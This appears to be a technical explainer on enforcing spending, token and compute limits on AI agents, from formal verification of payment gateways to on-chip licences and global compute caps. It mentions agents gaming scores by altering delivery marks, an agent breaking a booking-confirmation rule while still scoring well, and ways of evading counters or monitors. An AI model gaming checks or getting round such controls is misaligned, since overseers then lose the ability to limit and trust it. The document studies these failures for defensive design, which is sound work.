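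With several resources, an agent can be bound to run out eventually even without an opponent. *Fixed-Dimensional Energy Games are in Pseudo-Polynomial Time* (Jurdziński, Lazić and Schmitz, 2015) gives an example that is easy to adapt to the laboratory. The agent must make one exchange a day. At one office it swaps a dollar for a cloud credit, at another it swaps a credit for a dollar, and going from one office to the other and back uses up a dollar and a credit. No starting stock lasts forever, because staying at either office uses up one resource and each round trip reduces both.

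Jurdziński and colleagues also consider games with a maximum for each stock, which works like a holding limit. In one of their games, Player 1 can avoid running out but can't stop its total stock from growing, so it loses however high the maximum is. Letting Player 1 discard stock on its turns solves this. The laboratory's holding limit needs a similar provision. If the agent's account holds $14,500 and an unexpected refund of $800 arrives, the agent breaks the $15,000 limit without doing anything. Someone has to move the excess into another account or let the gateway refuse incoming money.

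A consumption Markov decision process is a simpler model, in which actions only use up the resource and certain "reload" states restore it to full. Blahoudek, Brázdil and colleagues (2020), in *Qualitative Controller Synthesis for Consumption Markov Decision Processes*, show how to find a strategy that never runs out and, with probability 1, keeps returning to its task. A monthly budget fits this model well, with the first of the month as the reload state. If the agent starts with $10,000 and places orders of $5,000, $1,000 and $2,000, it has $2,000 left and can't place a $3,000 order until the month ends. The laboratory can use the model to check whether a cap is too tight for the agent to keep the glove cupboard stocked indefinitely. *Polynomial-Time Algorithms for Multi-Agent Minimal-Capacity Planning* (2021) extends the approach to finding the smallest sufficient capacity.

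### What an agent can force with its budget

Logicians also have a notation for what an agent could do with its money. Alternating-time temporal logic describes what a group of agents can force to happen, whatever everyone else does. *Resource-bounded alternating-time temporal logic* (Alechina, Logan and colleagues, 2010) added costs to the actions. A typical formula means that a group can enforce an outcome with at most b_1 units of one resource and b_2 units of another (Alechina, 2015, *Reasoning about Resource-bounded Agents*).

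Supplier B requires a $12,000 deposit to open an account. With $10,000, the agent can't force the opening of an account alone, but it can get the same goods together with the colleague who lends out an existing account. To write down both statements, the specifier has to ask whom the agent might recruit.

The requirement "an agent with $10,000 cannot force the loss of a sample" still allows a loss in which the agent buys the wrong solvent and a technician happens to use it. A better requirement is that the staff and the gateway together can force the sample to stay intact, whatever the agent does with its $10,000. Proving this requires a model of the staff and the solvent as well as the ledger.

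Whether a program can answer such questions depends largely on whether resources can be replenished. A problem is decidable if some program always eventually gives the right answer, even if it takes impractically long. *Model-Checking for Resource-Bounded ATL with Production and Consumption of Resources* (2015) covers RB±ATL, a logic in which actions can produce resources as well as consume them. Its model-checking problem is decidable, unlike those of most logics of this type. For energy games, *The Complexity of Multi-Mean-Payoff and Multi-Energy Games* (2012) establishes how hard one basic question is to answer, and *Infinite-State Energy Games* (2014) finds several undecidable cases.

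| Question | Can resources return? | Decidable? | Cost in the worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can some strategy stay within budget with probability p? (Haase and Kiefer) | No | Yes | Exponential time |
| Can a group force an outcome within a bound? (Alechina, Logan and colleagues) | No | Yes | Efficient algorithm |
| Can a controller never run out and keep returning to its task? (Blahoudek and colleagues) | Yes, to full at set points | Yes | Polynomial time |
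| Is there any starting stock that wins an energy game? | Yes | Yes | coNP-complete, so no known fast method |
| Does a given starting stock win an energy game? (Jurdziński and colleagues) | Yes | Yes | Doubly exponential time, much less with a fixed number of resources and small quantities |
| Can a group force an outcome within a bound in RB±ATL? | Yes | Yes | At least exponential memory |
| Does a stock win when the system can nest tasks within tasks without limit? | Yes | No, even with one resource | None |

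The laboratory agent is one of the easier cases. *Resource Logics with a Diminishing Resource* (2018) gives simpler algorithms for systems in which every step uses up some resource that is never restored. For the agent, that resource is tokens, because a language model can't act without processing them. A refund may restore the agent's dollars, but not its tokens. If each step uses at least one token, a budget of 50 million tokens limits a month's run to 50 million steps.

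### Use with language-model agents

Developers of language-model agents have adopted resource counters, but apparently not yet the logics for reasoning about what a group of agents can force. In *Spend Less, Reason Better* (2026), an agent searches for answers under a hard budget, and the state includes its remaining tool calls and output tokens, much as in McMahan and Zhu's construction. Ye and Tan cite Alechina, Logan and colleagues only as a direction for future work. *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (2026) reports that no known work applies this kind of verification to the rules by which language-model agents negotiate, and instead checks individual messages as the agents send them.

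Sikaroudi's experiments show why the record matters as well as the result. The rule required an airline's agent to get an explicit "yes" from the customer before changing a booking, and simulated customers pressed the agent to skip this step. When the rule was only in its instructions, an agent based on GPT-4.1 broke it in 13 of 50 tasks. The agent never broke the rule with Concordat, software that withheld the booking tools until the customer's message contained a "yes". However, Concordat and the scoring used the same test for a "yes". In a run with another model, the agent without Concordat broke the rule in 13 tasks but still received full marks on 8 of them because the final bookings were correct.

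### Linear logic and the claim that resource bounds are enough

In ordinary logic, a true statement stays true however often someone uses it. From "I have $40", "$40 buys solvent" and "$40 buys gloves", it follows that I can get solvent and that I can get gloves, but the logic doesn't represent the fact that I can't get both. Linear logic, which Jean-Yves Girard introduced in 1987, treats each statement as a resource that a step of reasoning uses up. *DeepLL* (2025) explains it as rewriting a collection of items. The rule "$40 ⊸ solvent" replaces $40 in the collection with solvent, so the $40 is no longer there to buy gloves.

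Programmers can use the same idea to protect a budget. Khan (2026), in *Token Budgets*, implemented a budget in Rust, whose compiler rejects a program that copies the budget or spends the same part twice. The budget is "affine", meaning the program may leave money unspent. Khan stresses that the compiler protects only the bookkeeping, while ordinary arithmetic enforces the dollar limit as the program runs. With a single agent, a four-line Python counter did just as well, with no overspending in 30 runs. The compiler has an advantage when several agents share a budget.

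A much stronger proposal is that finite resources prevent reward hacking in an agent that reasons in linear logic, so nobody would have to specify human values. Reward hacking is getting a high score by exploiting a flaw in how people calculate it. The main theorem is that an agent with resources R can do at most R in total harm. The proof assumes that each action's harm is at most f(r), where r is the amount of resources the action uses and f is an increasing function, and then adds up the actions.

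That assumption contains nearly everything that needs proving. The $40 bottle of solvent that ruins a year of samples is a counterexample to any modest f. The addition is also wrong, because it needs the sum of the f(r) to be no larger than f of the total, which isn't true of every increasing function. If f(r) is the square root of r, a hundred actions that each use 1 unit of the resource can do 100 units of harm, while the formula allows only 10. Even with a suitable f, the proof would only limit harm to f(R), which may be far larger than R.

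None of this involves the agent's reward. To address reward hacking, the proposal requires the agent to spend resources criticising every action before taking it. The corresponding theorem, that the agent criticises every action, only restates this rule. It doesn't show that the criticism finds any problems, and an agent can spend 10,000 tokens approving a bad idea. A tight budget might even encourage cheating. If the laboratory scores its agent by the number of orders marked "delivered", the agent can use a few tokens to change the marks instead of spending money on the goods.

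The proposal also reports twelve times fewer safety violations than an unconstrained optimiser, in tests that include moving around a 10-by-10 grid. If some violations remain, the method reduces them but does not rule them out. The comparison also can't show that linear logic was responsible, because the constrained agent had limits and a compulsory review that the unconstrained one lacked. A fairer test would give the comparison agent the same review and limits, but enforce the limits with an ordinary counter.

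## Proving that the software enforces the limit

An ordinary counter can enforce a cap if the program that updates it works correctly. That program might skip the check for orders in euros, or miscount when two orders arrive at once. A proof can rule out such errors, at least in the mathematical model of the program.

The proof is about the payment gateway, so it doesn't require understanding how the AI model works. If the gateway refuses every order that would take the month's total above $10,000, the limit holds whether the orders come from a careful model, a deceitful one or a random number generator.

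### Treating the model as a source of arbitrary requests

In *Containment Verification*, Moon and Varshney (2026) turn this idea into a theorem about agent frameworks, the software that receives a model's outputs and carries out the actions. They compare the idea to the control rods of a nuclear reactor, which drop by gravity when active control fails. The laboratory could apply their method to its gateway.

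Moon and Varshney begin by replacing the model with a procedure that contains no code. They write the proof in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in proof checker. The only information Dafny has about the procedure is the type of value it returns, so Dafny accepts a proof only if it works for every value of that type. If an order consists of a supplier and a price, the proof has to cover orders for $40, $4 billion and −$3,000.

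The specifier then describes the policy as an abstract machine, which is much simpler than the real program. For one month's spending, the machine needs only one number, d, the amount spent so far, which starts at 0. When a request with price x arrives, the machine pays and adds x to d if x is at least 0 and d + x is at most 10,000. Otherwise it does nothing. Proving that d never exceeds 10,000 is easy, because d starts below the limit and no step can raise it above the limit.

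The real gateway is messier, with a database of orders and several currencies. The specifier has to show that it refines the abstract machine, meaning that it never does anything the abstract machine could not do. This takes a rule for matching the two machines' states, such as "the accepted orders add up to d", and three proofs:

1. The two machines start in matching states. Here, an empty database matches d = 0.
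2. Whenever the states match, every step the gateway can take has a counterpart in the abstract machine. The counterpart answers the same request, has a matching effect and leads to matching states again.
3. If the abstract machine's step obeys the policy, so does the gateway's.

The gateway and the abstract machine start in matching states, so by the second proof the abstract machine can follow the gateway through any sequence of requests, one at a time. The abstract machine obeys the policy at every step, so by the third proof the gateway does too. This argument doesn't depend on which model sent the requests, so it holds equally for a more capable model.

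A bug shows up as a step in the software that has no counterpart in the abstract machine. Suppose the gateway skips the check for orders in euros. When d is 9,990, the gateway will pay for a €500 order, but the abstract machine has no step that makes this payment. The second proof fails, so Dafny rejects the program.

Moon and Varshney tested the method on PocketFlow, a framework of about 100 lines. They gave the model four types of action and proved three invariants: the agent reads files only inside one folder, calls only tools on an approved list, and never takes more than a fixed number of steps. The step limit is the simplest kind of resource cap. A spending cap would add each order's price to the counter instead of adding 1.

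Moon and Varshney did four runs on two workflows, one that reads files and one that looks up documents before answering. Dafny took 1.2 to 2.5 seconds to check each path through a workflow. Writing the specifications and proofs took far more work. Language models did this part, using between 1.6 and 3.4 million tokens per run.

PocketFlow is a tiny framework, and Moon and Varshney leave larger ones with dozens of action types to future work. They also point out that the guarantee weakens as the permitted actions get broader. If one of the laboratory's permitted actions were "run any command on this computer", the proof would cover whether the agent may run a command, but not what the command does.

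### Effects that bypass the gateway

The theorem covers what the framework does in response to requests. It applies to the rest of the world only if effect exclusivity holds, meaning that every outside effect of the agent passes through the framework. Moon and Varshney list several ways this can fail, including direct calls to other code, open network access, operating system flaws and hardware faults.

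Other verified systems have the same limitation. *L3M* (2026) describes software for running agents, with proofs in Lean, another proof checker. The software's checks on processes and network use don't cover the unrestricted command line that an agent gets with the broadest permissions. *Agenra* (2026) has a verified core for granting permissions and tracking finite quotas, but its proofs don't cover hidden effects or the declarations of what each tool does. A wrong declaration could be expensive. For example, if one supplier treats a "request for a quote" as an order, a gateway that relies on the tool's name will count the order as $0.

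The laboratory can make effect exclusivity more plausible by giving the agent's computer no network connection except to the gateway, and by letting only the gateway hold card details and supplier passwords. Exclusivity then depends on the operating system. In 2009 Klein and colleagues published a proof of this kind for seL4, a small kernel (the core of an operating system), but ordinary systems such as Linux have none. Moon and Varshney mention Copy Fail, a Linux kernel flaw that let users gain extra privileges and went undiscovered for nearly a decade. They recommend using isolation and proof together, since each covers failures that the other does not.

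The program that runs may also differ from its mathematical description. *Mechanized Foundations of Structural Governance* (2026) compared a running system with its formal description on over 70,000 random sequences of instructions and found no disagreement. It also uses code generated directly from the proofs, which leaves less room for mistakes. Even then, the computer has to execute the code as written, which is one reason for interest in tamper-resistant chips.

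### A meter that nobody updates

A proof can also succeed because the property it proves is empty. In Moon and Varshney's second workflow, the agent was supposed to read only documents on a permitted list. The specification template had a field for tool calls and a list of approved tools, but no field for documents.

When the language model writing the property wasn't given the workflow's code, it used the tool-call field as a stand-in for documents, and the proof checked actual entries. When it was given the code, it identified the mismatch between tool calls and documents and left the field empty throughout. The rule "every recorded tool call is on the approved list" was then vacuously true, meaning it held only because there were no recorded tool calls. Dafny accepted this proof even though it didn't limit which documents the agent could read.

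Moon and Varshney used three safeguards against poor specifications. The specification had to be valid Dafny, and the proof had to fail both when its contents were removed and when it contained a deliberate error. The empty property passed all three because they tested other parts of the proof.

The same mistake would make a spending cap useless. If a programmer forgets the line that adds each price to d, the counter stays at 0. Then "always (d ≤ 10,000)" is true and Dafny will prove it, even if the agent spends a million dollars.

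That suggests an easy test: asking the verifier to prove a cap that ought to be false. If it can prove "always (d ≤ 1)" for a laboratory that routinely buys $40 bottles of solvent, the meter is broken. But a meter that records orders from only one supplier would pass this test, so the specifier should also require d to rise by exactly x whenever a payment of x dollars leaves the gateway. Moon and Varshney's framework allows such a rule because its policies can refer to the payment itself as well as to the record of it.

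Planting errors in a model also helps test whether its checker works. *Falsifiable Release Gates for Self-Improving Systems* (2026) describes a model of an agent with 273 reachable states and a checker that confirms five invariants in all of them, including one about staying within budget. The checker comes with five broken versions of the model and catches each one. This shows that the checker can reject a faulty model, but the test covers only errors that somebody thought to plant.

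A gateway that refuses every order satisfies the cap, so a useful specification must also require the gateway to accept any valid order that fits within the budget.

### Five workers and one budget

Suppose the laboratory runs five copies of its agent at once, all sharing the $10,000. Each action can cost up to $400, and the gateway receives the exact cost only afterwards. It checks that the recorded total is below $10,000 before each action, and adds the action's cost to that total when the bill arrives.

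With $9,999 on record, all five workers send requests at the same moment and pass the check. Each then spends $400, so the total reaches $11,999. In general, n workers whose actions cost at most m each can take spending to just under B + n·m, where B is the budget. A stricter check, that the recorded total plus $400 is at most $10,000, helps only a little, because all five workers can pass it when the recorded total is $9,600 and take the total to $11,600.

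Khan found the same problem in practice. Tools that add up costs after each call to a language model let through one call that exceeds the budget, even with a single agent. Parallel workers that shared a budget without coordination overspent in all 30 runs, but they never overspent when they used a counter that only one worker could access at a time.

Moon and Varshney's theorem would not rule out this error, because their model handles only one action at a time. A laboratory could prove its gateway correct and still overspend by running five copies of it at once against one database.

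The remedy is to reserve the maximum cost before each action. The gateway keeps two numbers, c for settled spending and r for money it has reserved:

- **Before an action:** if c + r + m ≤ B, add m to r and let the action go ahead. Otherwise refuse it.
- **After the action:** when the real cost x is known, subtract m from r and add x to c.

The check and the reservation must be one indivisible step, so that no other worker can act between them. A reservation can't take c + r above B, because the gateway has just checked. Settling an action can't raise c + r either, because x is at most m. So c + r never exceeds B, and real spending never exceeds c + r. With $9,600 on record and no reservations, the first worker reserves the last $400 and the gateway rejects the other four requests. The hard cap holds again, but up to $399.99 can be left unspent at the end of the month.

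This argument covers a whole month because it covers every kind of step that can change the two numbers. A proof about a single step is weaker. For example, the budget theorem in *L3M* covers one successful call in which a program lends parts of its budget to others. Covering a whole run would require a further proof about later loans, returns and updates.

#### Knowing the maximum

A reservation works only if m is the most the action can cost. For calls to a language model, Khan's guarantee assumes that the software never underestimates the input tokens, that the provider respects the limit on output tokens and reports its charges truthfully, and that prices don't change during the session. Reasoning models break the assumption about output tokens, because providers bill for hidden reasoning that the output limit doesn't cover.

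A cautious maximum also ties up money. Khan's default method reserved four to six times the actual cost. Counting the tokens exactly reduced this to between 1 and 1.1 times, but added roughly one to two seconds to each call. The laboratory gets back any reserved money it doesn't spend, so an overestimate mostly delays other orders. Near the end of the budget, though, the gateway may refuse a $50 order because it has to allow for $400.

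#### Lost replies

A gateway can still overspend if it releases reserved money too early. Suppose the agent orders a $400 pump and the supplier's reply gets lost. After a minute the gateway marks the order as failed and releases the $400, which another worker spends. Then the supplier ships the pump and charges for it.

Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation*, prove that a stricter rule avoids this. The money stays reserved until the gateway has either an authentic receipt or proof that the order had no effect and can't take effect later. If neither ever arrives, the gateway writes the money off rather than refunding it. They also tested a deliberately faulty version that gives refunds after a timeout, and their checks caught it. Their proofs also depend on effect exclusivity, because they assume the gateway controls every relevant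 effect.

*Agent libOS* (2026) describes a similar system for tool calls, computing time and other resources. If the outcome of an action is unknown and there is no better measurement, the system counts the full reserved amount as used. This may overstate what the agent used, but overstating can't let the agent exceed the cap.

### Metering a program or proving its cost in advance

The gateway can stop a job when the budget runs out, but by then the job may have used 499 GPU-hours and produced nothing. It would be better to know how many GPU-hours the job will need before starting it. Computer scientists have worked on both stopping ordinary programs at a limit and predicting their resource use in advance.

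The best-known metering system is gas on Ethereum, a blockchain on which people run small programs called smart contracts. *Running on Fumes* (Albert, Gordillo and colleagues, 2018) explains that every instruction costs a set amount of gas, and whoever starts the program pays for the gas and sets a limit on it. If the program needs more, it stops with an error. Nobody has to understand the program in advance, and even an endless loop stops. The limit depends on the machine charging for every instruction, and it protects other people's computers only if the gas charged roughly matches the computing resources used.

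Metering doesn't show that a program will finish. Albert and colleagues give the example of a lottery contract that searches the tickets for the winner, so the draw can use more gas as people buy more tickets. A contract that accumulates too much data can get stuck permanently because no affordable amount of gas is enough to run it.

Albert and colleagues therefore built a tool that calculates an upper limit on gas before the program runs. It maps all the paths through the code, works out how the data change on each pass through a loop, and turns this into equations for the gas used. The solution is a formula, such as a fixed amount plus an amount per ticket. The tool found upper limits for 91.85% of 258,541 functions in real contracts, leaving about 21,000 without one. No tool can succeed on every program, because no general method can tell whether any given program will ever stop.

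*Preventing Out-of-Gas Exceptions by Typing* (2024) instead uses rules that assign each piece of code a maximum number of steps. The rules can't handle some code, such as certain loops, but the paper suggests letting programmers attach their own proof for a checker to verify. This is the idea behind proof-carrying code, in which whoever supplies a program also supplies a proof about it. A resource certificate is such a proof about how much of a resource the program uses. Finding the proof may be hard, but checking it is usually easy, and the recipient doesn't have to trust the supplier. This would suit the laboratory well if the agent writes its own analysis scripts, because the agent could find the proofs and the staff would need to trust only the checker.

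Certificates can also make run-time checks unnecessary. Aspinall, Maier and Stark developed a method for programs that book a resource in bulk before using it. If a script books 200 GPU-hours and then runs 200 jobs of at most one hour each, a proof that the jobs stay within the booking would let the job queue skip the check before each job.

#### Spreading the cost over a whole run

Adding up the worst case of every step can give a bound that is far too high. Suppose a script uses 1 unit of a resource to add each order to a list, and 10 units to send the list whenever it contains ten orders. A step can use at most 11 units, so this method gives a bound of 1,100 units for 100 orders. The script actually uses 200, because it sends the list only ten times.

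Amortised analysis finds the lower figure by reserving part of the allowance for small steps to cover large ones. Suppose it allots q units to each order and reserves p of them for sending the list. The reserve from ten orders must cover the 10 units needed to send the list, so 10p must be at least 10. Each order also uses 1 unit itself, so q must be at least 1 + p. The smallest solution is p = 1 and q = 2, which gives 200 units for 100 orders. Automatic versions of the method derive such inequalities from the program's code and solve them with a standard solver. Researchers are still extending the method to more kinds of data and programs, as in *Automatic Amortized Resource Analysis with Regular Recursive Types* (2023) and *Handling Exceptions and Effects with Automatic Resource Analysis* (2026).

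| Method | What it establishes | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Gas | Any program stops when its gas runs out | The machine charges for every instruction |
| Gas bound (Albert and colleagues) | A function won't run out if the limit is above the bound | The analysis is correct and uses the right gas prices |
| Resource certificate | One particular program uses at most the stated amount | The checker is correct and the stated costs match the machine |
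| Amortised analysis | A whole run costs at most a formula based on its input | The cost of each basic operation is right |
| Containment verification | The framework obeys the policy whatever the model requests | Effect exclusivity, a policy that captures the intended cap, and no interference between parallel actions |

None of the methods for calculating resource use in advance can predict how long a language model will keep working. If the agent's main loop runs until the model signals that it is done, the code contains no limit, and the framework has to supply one, such as PocketFlow's step counter. A proof in advance can still make metering less wasteful. If analysis shows that a script needs at most 30 GPU-hours, the job queue can reserve 30 instead of a cautious guess of 200.

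## Enforcing compute and energy limits in hardware

A proof about a payment gateway or a job queue assumes that the computer runs the program as written. An agent that gained administrator rights could replace the program or reset its counter. Some researchers therefore want to put a meter in the chip or the building's wiring, where software cannot change it.

Young makes a general case for physical limits, arguing that the approach of most safety work, which tries to specify correct behaviour through software, data and rules, has theoretical as well as practical limitations. According to a proof in Young's ongoing work, even simplified versions of the problem of a system verifying the meaning of its own behaviour are NP-complete. Young also uses information theory to argue that any specification of an ambiguous outside concept such as "harm" must be incomplete, whereas a physical bound does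 not need such a specification.

The laboratory could apply this idea with a circuit breaker that cuts the rack's power if it draws more than 3 kilowatts. The rack then couldn't keep more than four 700-watt chips running at full power, whatever the agent's goal. The breaker works without a definition of harm, though whoever chose 3 kilowatts presumably had some harm in mind. The incompleteness argument also supports ordinary spending caps, which don't require a definition of harm either, but a hardware limit still holds when the software fails.

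### Licences for a fixed amount of computation

A breaker limits how fast the computers can work, but a budget has to limit the total. One way to do that on a chip is with a licence, a digital message that permits a stated amount of computation before a stated date. A typical version works like this:

1. The chip generates a random number that it will not use again.
2. The owner sends this number to the licence issuer, who adds a budget and an expiry date and signs the message with a secret key.
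3. The chip checks the signature against a public key built into its circuits. If the signature is valid, the chip adds the budget to its allowance.
4. Each operation reduces the allowance. The chip stops when the allowance runs out or the licence expires.

The random number prevents the owner from loading the same licence twice. The chip needs no network connection, because someone can carry the licence in by hand. *Resourced Authority* (2026), a proposal for governing AI agents, separates the slow decision about how much to license from the fast metering on the chip. The metering must never wait for the licence issuer.

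These proposals usually measure computation in floating-point operations, or FLOP, single arithmetic steps such as one multiplication. FLOP/s means operations per second. An Nvidia H100, a common AI chip, performs very roughly 10^15 FLOP/s, so the laboratory agent's 500 GPU-hours come to about 1.8 × 10^21 FLOP.

The chip also has to store its remaining allowance while the power is off, or the owner could restore the full allowance by unplugging it. Engineers use monotonic counters, which can move in only one direction, together with memory that keeps its contents without power. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) lists the security of these parts as an open research question, partly because attackers would have much more reason to break them once a cap depended on them. Expiry dates require a secure clock. A chip could count its own working cycles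 instead, but then its owner could leave it idle and use the remaining time later.

*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) proposes spreading thousands of small security blocks across a chip, so that an attacker who disabled one would achieve little. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, reports that each block would need fewer than 40,000 transistors. Ten thousand blocks would therefore use fewer than 400 million transistors, or less than 0.5% of the H100's 80 billion.

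### Counting across many chips

A licence on one chip doesn't limit a training run that uses ten thousand chips. Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or flexHEGs, are meant to solve this problem. *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2024) proposes sealing each AI chip in an enclosure with a second, much simpler processor. Everything that enters or leaves the AI chip passes through a checkpoint, the interlock, where the second processor can inspect and block it. Breaking the enclosure erases the secret keys and permanently disables the AI chip, for example by blowing many microscopic fuses. A later version, *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025), makes permanent disablement optional and allows one processor to manage several chips.

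The guarantees are "flexible" because the rules are software that the authorised parties can update. One rule might limit the total computation behind any trained model. Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, explain how the processors could count it:

1. Each chip restarts, which clears its memory. Its processor chooses a new session number and sets its count to zero.
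2. Whenever a chip sends data to another, its processor attaches a log with a separate count for every chip that contributed to the data.
3. The receiving processor adds any new chips to its own log. For chips already listed, it keeps the higher count.

The separate entries prevent double counting. Suppose chip A performs 2,000 operations and sends the result to chip B, which performs 1,000 more and sends its result back. If each chip kept only a single total, B would report 3,000, which already includes A's 2,000, and A would add that to its own 2,000 and get 5,000. With separate entries, the log shows 2,000 for A and 1,000 for B, for a correct total of 3,000. Petrie and Aarne estimate that a log covering a million chips would take about 30 megabytes, which is small compared with the data such chips normally exchange.

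A processor can then refuse to combine results if the total would exceed the limit. If a chip is still computing while it sends its results, the count it attached at the start may be too low. So the processor adds a reserve to the count in advance and stops the transmission if the chip uses up that reserve, much as the payment gateway reserves the maximum cost of an order.

A developer could still cheat by exporting a half-trained model and reloading it as "outside data", which would reset the count to zero. Petrie and Aarne suggest that an auditor could inspect incoming data, or the processor could accept it only after a delay. With a limit of 10^26 FLOP per run and a three-month delay, they calculate that reaching 10^27 FLOP through repeated restarts would take at least 30 months.

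Petrie and colleagues also describe a simpler rule that limits the size of a cluster. Chips form a fixed group with a total speed below some threshold and can exchange data with outside chips only very slowly. This works because training a large model usually requires fast links between chips. Enforcing this rule doesn't require knowing what the chips are computing, so small clusters could be exempt from all the other rules.

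### Slowing a chip down

Stopping a chip also stops any harmless work on it. *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* (Ma, Forzani and colleagues, 2026) proposes slowing the chip down instead, by restricting the memory systems that supply its data. The paper assumes an AI agent may control all the software on the machine but can't alter the chip. The throttle therefore has no software interface, and a signal to activate it from outside would need a valid signature.

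Different throttles slow different parts of a language model's work. In simulations of an Nvidia A100, making one of the chip's memory caches eight times slower to respond reduced the speed at which a model writes its answer by 80%, but hardly affected how fast it reads the prompt. Shrinking the cache to one-eighth of its size could slow reading by 80% without affecting writing, so slowing both would require combining throttles. Ma and colleagues estimate that the extra circuitry would be negligible, but they haven't built it into a chip.

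A throttle is a rate limit, so a job running at one-fifth of the normal speed takes five times as long but can still finish, unless a budget also caps its total use. The delay gives people time to investigate, but someone first has to notice a problem. Ma and colleagues leave detection to other research.

### Aguirre's caps

In Keep the Future Human's *How to not build AGI*, Anthony Aguirre proposes worldwide limits on computation to prevent AI systems from developing into superintelligence, which he believes nobody could control. Governments would cap the total computation behind any AI model's output at 10^27 FLOP and a model's running speed at 10^20 FLOP/s. Developers would have to report models above 10^25 FLOP or 10^18 FLOP/s. The caps are starting values that governments could change.

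Keep the Future Human's *Appendixes* give an example of how governments could introduce the limits:

1. **Pause.** The US government asks companies that are based in the US, do business there or use US-made chips to stop new training runs that might exceed 10^27 FLOP. It encourages other countries to do the same and may lift the pause if they refuse.
2. **US licensing.** Within about a year, companies must register training runs above 10^25 FLOP. Fast-linked clusters capable of 10^18 FLOP/s need regular permission from a remote "governor", who receives usage data and requests for more computation.
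3. **International oversight.** The US, China and other countries that make advanced chips create an agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). Operators report their use to it and to their own governments, and members restrict chip exports to countries that stay out.
4. **International enforcement.** The hardware reports usage directly to the agency. Member countries turn the agreed limits into law, and the agency can lower them to compensate for better algorithms or raise them if that is safe.

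The governor's permission works like the licence described above. If each permission covers only a small amount of computation, the governor can stop a model by not renewing its permission. The hardware could also limit which chips may connect and check where a chip is. For example, if a chip returns a signed message within two milliseconds of a request, it must be within 300 kilometres of the sender, because no signal travels faster than light. A slow reply doesn't show that the chip is farther away, because the network may be busy.

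Aguirre argues that the scheme is practical because a handful of companies control the supply of advanced chips. He doesn't claim it would make AI safe in general. He thinks that unless the limits were quite low, they would probably not prevent human-level AI that could seriously disrupt society.

### From operations to chips and megawatts

The speed cap is easier to picture as a building full of chips. Aguirre estimates that 10^18 FLOP/s takes about 1,000 H100s or 100 B200s, a later Nvidia chip. That means 10^15 FLOP/s for each H100 and 10^16 for each B200. Dividing the cap by these speeds gives the number of chips, and multiplying by the power of each chip gives the megawatts:

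| Step | H100 | B200 |
|---|---|---|
| Speed of one chip | 10^15 FLOP/s | 10^16 FLOP/s |
| Chips needed for 10^20 FLOP/s | 100,000 | 10,000 |
| Power of one chip | 700 W | up to 1,200 W |
| Power for all chips | 70 MW | 12 MW |
| Power for the site, if everything else adds 50% | 105 MW | 18 MW |

The 50% figure for cooling, networks and other equipment is an assumption, and real sites vary. At Aguirre's price of about $5 million per 100 B200s, the 10,000 chips would cost around $500 million. They would take 10^7 seconds, or 116 days, to reach the other cap of 10^27 FLOP.

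These figures depend on what counts as an operation. Petrie and Aarne give the H100 a maximum of 1.98 × 10^15 operations per second for 8-bit numbers, which are less precise. At that speed, about 50,500 H100s would reach the cap and draw 35 MW. Aguirre's tenfold difference between the two chips probably also reflects a change in precision. A legal cap would therefore have to specify the kind of arithmetic and whether it limits a chip's maximum or actual speed.

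### Electricity as an independent check

An inspector can use the same arithmetic in reverse to estimate a site's maximum compute from its power draw. By the figures above, a B200 performs at most about 8.3 × 10^12 operations per joule, so a site whose chips draw 10 MW can't exceed 8.3 × 10^19 FLOP/s. If neither the site nor its supplier has more efficient chips, the inspector can confirm from the electricity meter alone that the site is below the cap.

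The meter is much less informative at larger sites. Chips drawing 70 MW could be H100s running exactly at the cap or B200s running at nearly six times the cap. The inspector would have to know which chips were inside, and a more efficient generation of chips would make even the 10 MW bound out of date.

Ansari points out that power monitoring alone also can't distinguish AI training from other heavy computing, such as climate simulations, and that no published study has measured how often it would raise false alarms. As with the laboratory's rack, power monitoring works best as a check on other records, and Petrie and Aarne suggest using it this way.

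### A cap on the building and a cap on the agent

The laboratory agent's 500 GPU-hours a month equal one H100 running about 70% of the time, or roughly 7 × 10^14 FLOP/s on average. Aguirre's speed cap is more than 140,000 times higher. A limit on a whole installation can therefore help prevent superintelligence but be irrelevant to a purchasing agent. It also doesn't divide the compute among agents, so one agent could use the entire allowance.

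Aguirre's definitions leave it unclear whether the speed cap applies to a single AI system or a whole data centre. He defines a model's running speed as the computation that could have affected its next output, divided by the time between outputs. Suppose 100,000 H100s run one model for a million unrelated customers. One customer's request doesn't affect another's answer, so by this definition each customer accounts for an average of only 10^14 FLOP/s. But Aguirre also says that the speed of a model running steadily is approximately that of the whole cluster, which puts the same data centre exactly at the cap. The definition seems better suited to limiting one AI system, and the approximation to limiting a data centre. If the copies of the model serving different customers read each other's work, their computation could be counted together under both the definition and the approximation.

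The total cap creates a similar difficulty, because it includes the training of the model that produced the output. If the laboratory agent runs on a model that took 10^26 FLOP to train, a month of its own work adds about 0.002% to the total, so the agent could work for decades before the total changed noticeably.

To cap one agent in hardware, the laboratory could give it its own chip and license that chip for 500 hours a month. On shared chips, the hardware can measure total use, but it relies on software labels to identify the agent behind each job. Even with its own chip, the agent could use computers elsewhere unless effect exclusivity holds.

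### What exists so far

Ansari reviewed 20 hardware mechanisms in April 2026 and concluded that on-chip metering still needed research and development. He cites earlier estimates that such mechanisms would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to become widespread. H100s already have counters for operations and power use, but Nvidia designed the counters for debugging, and software can access them through the chip's firmware. Ansari thinks they could help regulators who deal with cooperative companies but would be weak against anyone trying to cheat.

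Aguirre is more optimistic and writes that current chips have the hardware for a first version. He notes that Apple can lock lost devices remotely and that Intel and IBM sell processors with features that customers pay to unlock. These examples show that manufacturers can restrict hardware after selling it, but they are weaker evidence that the restrictions would hold against a government determined to break them.

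In 2024, Petrie and colleagues described work on an early flexHEG prototype made from off-the-shelf parts for less than $5,000, mostly for the AI processor. They did not intend it to meet all their security requirements. Another early prototype measures power use in fine detail. Nvidia offers "confidential computing", which can produce signed records of the software a chip ran. As of April 2025, according to Petrie and Aarne, Nvidia did not claim that this would withstand sophisticated physical tampering.

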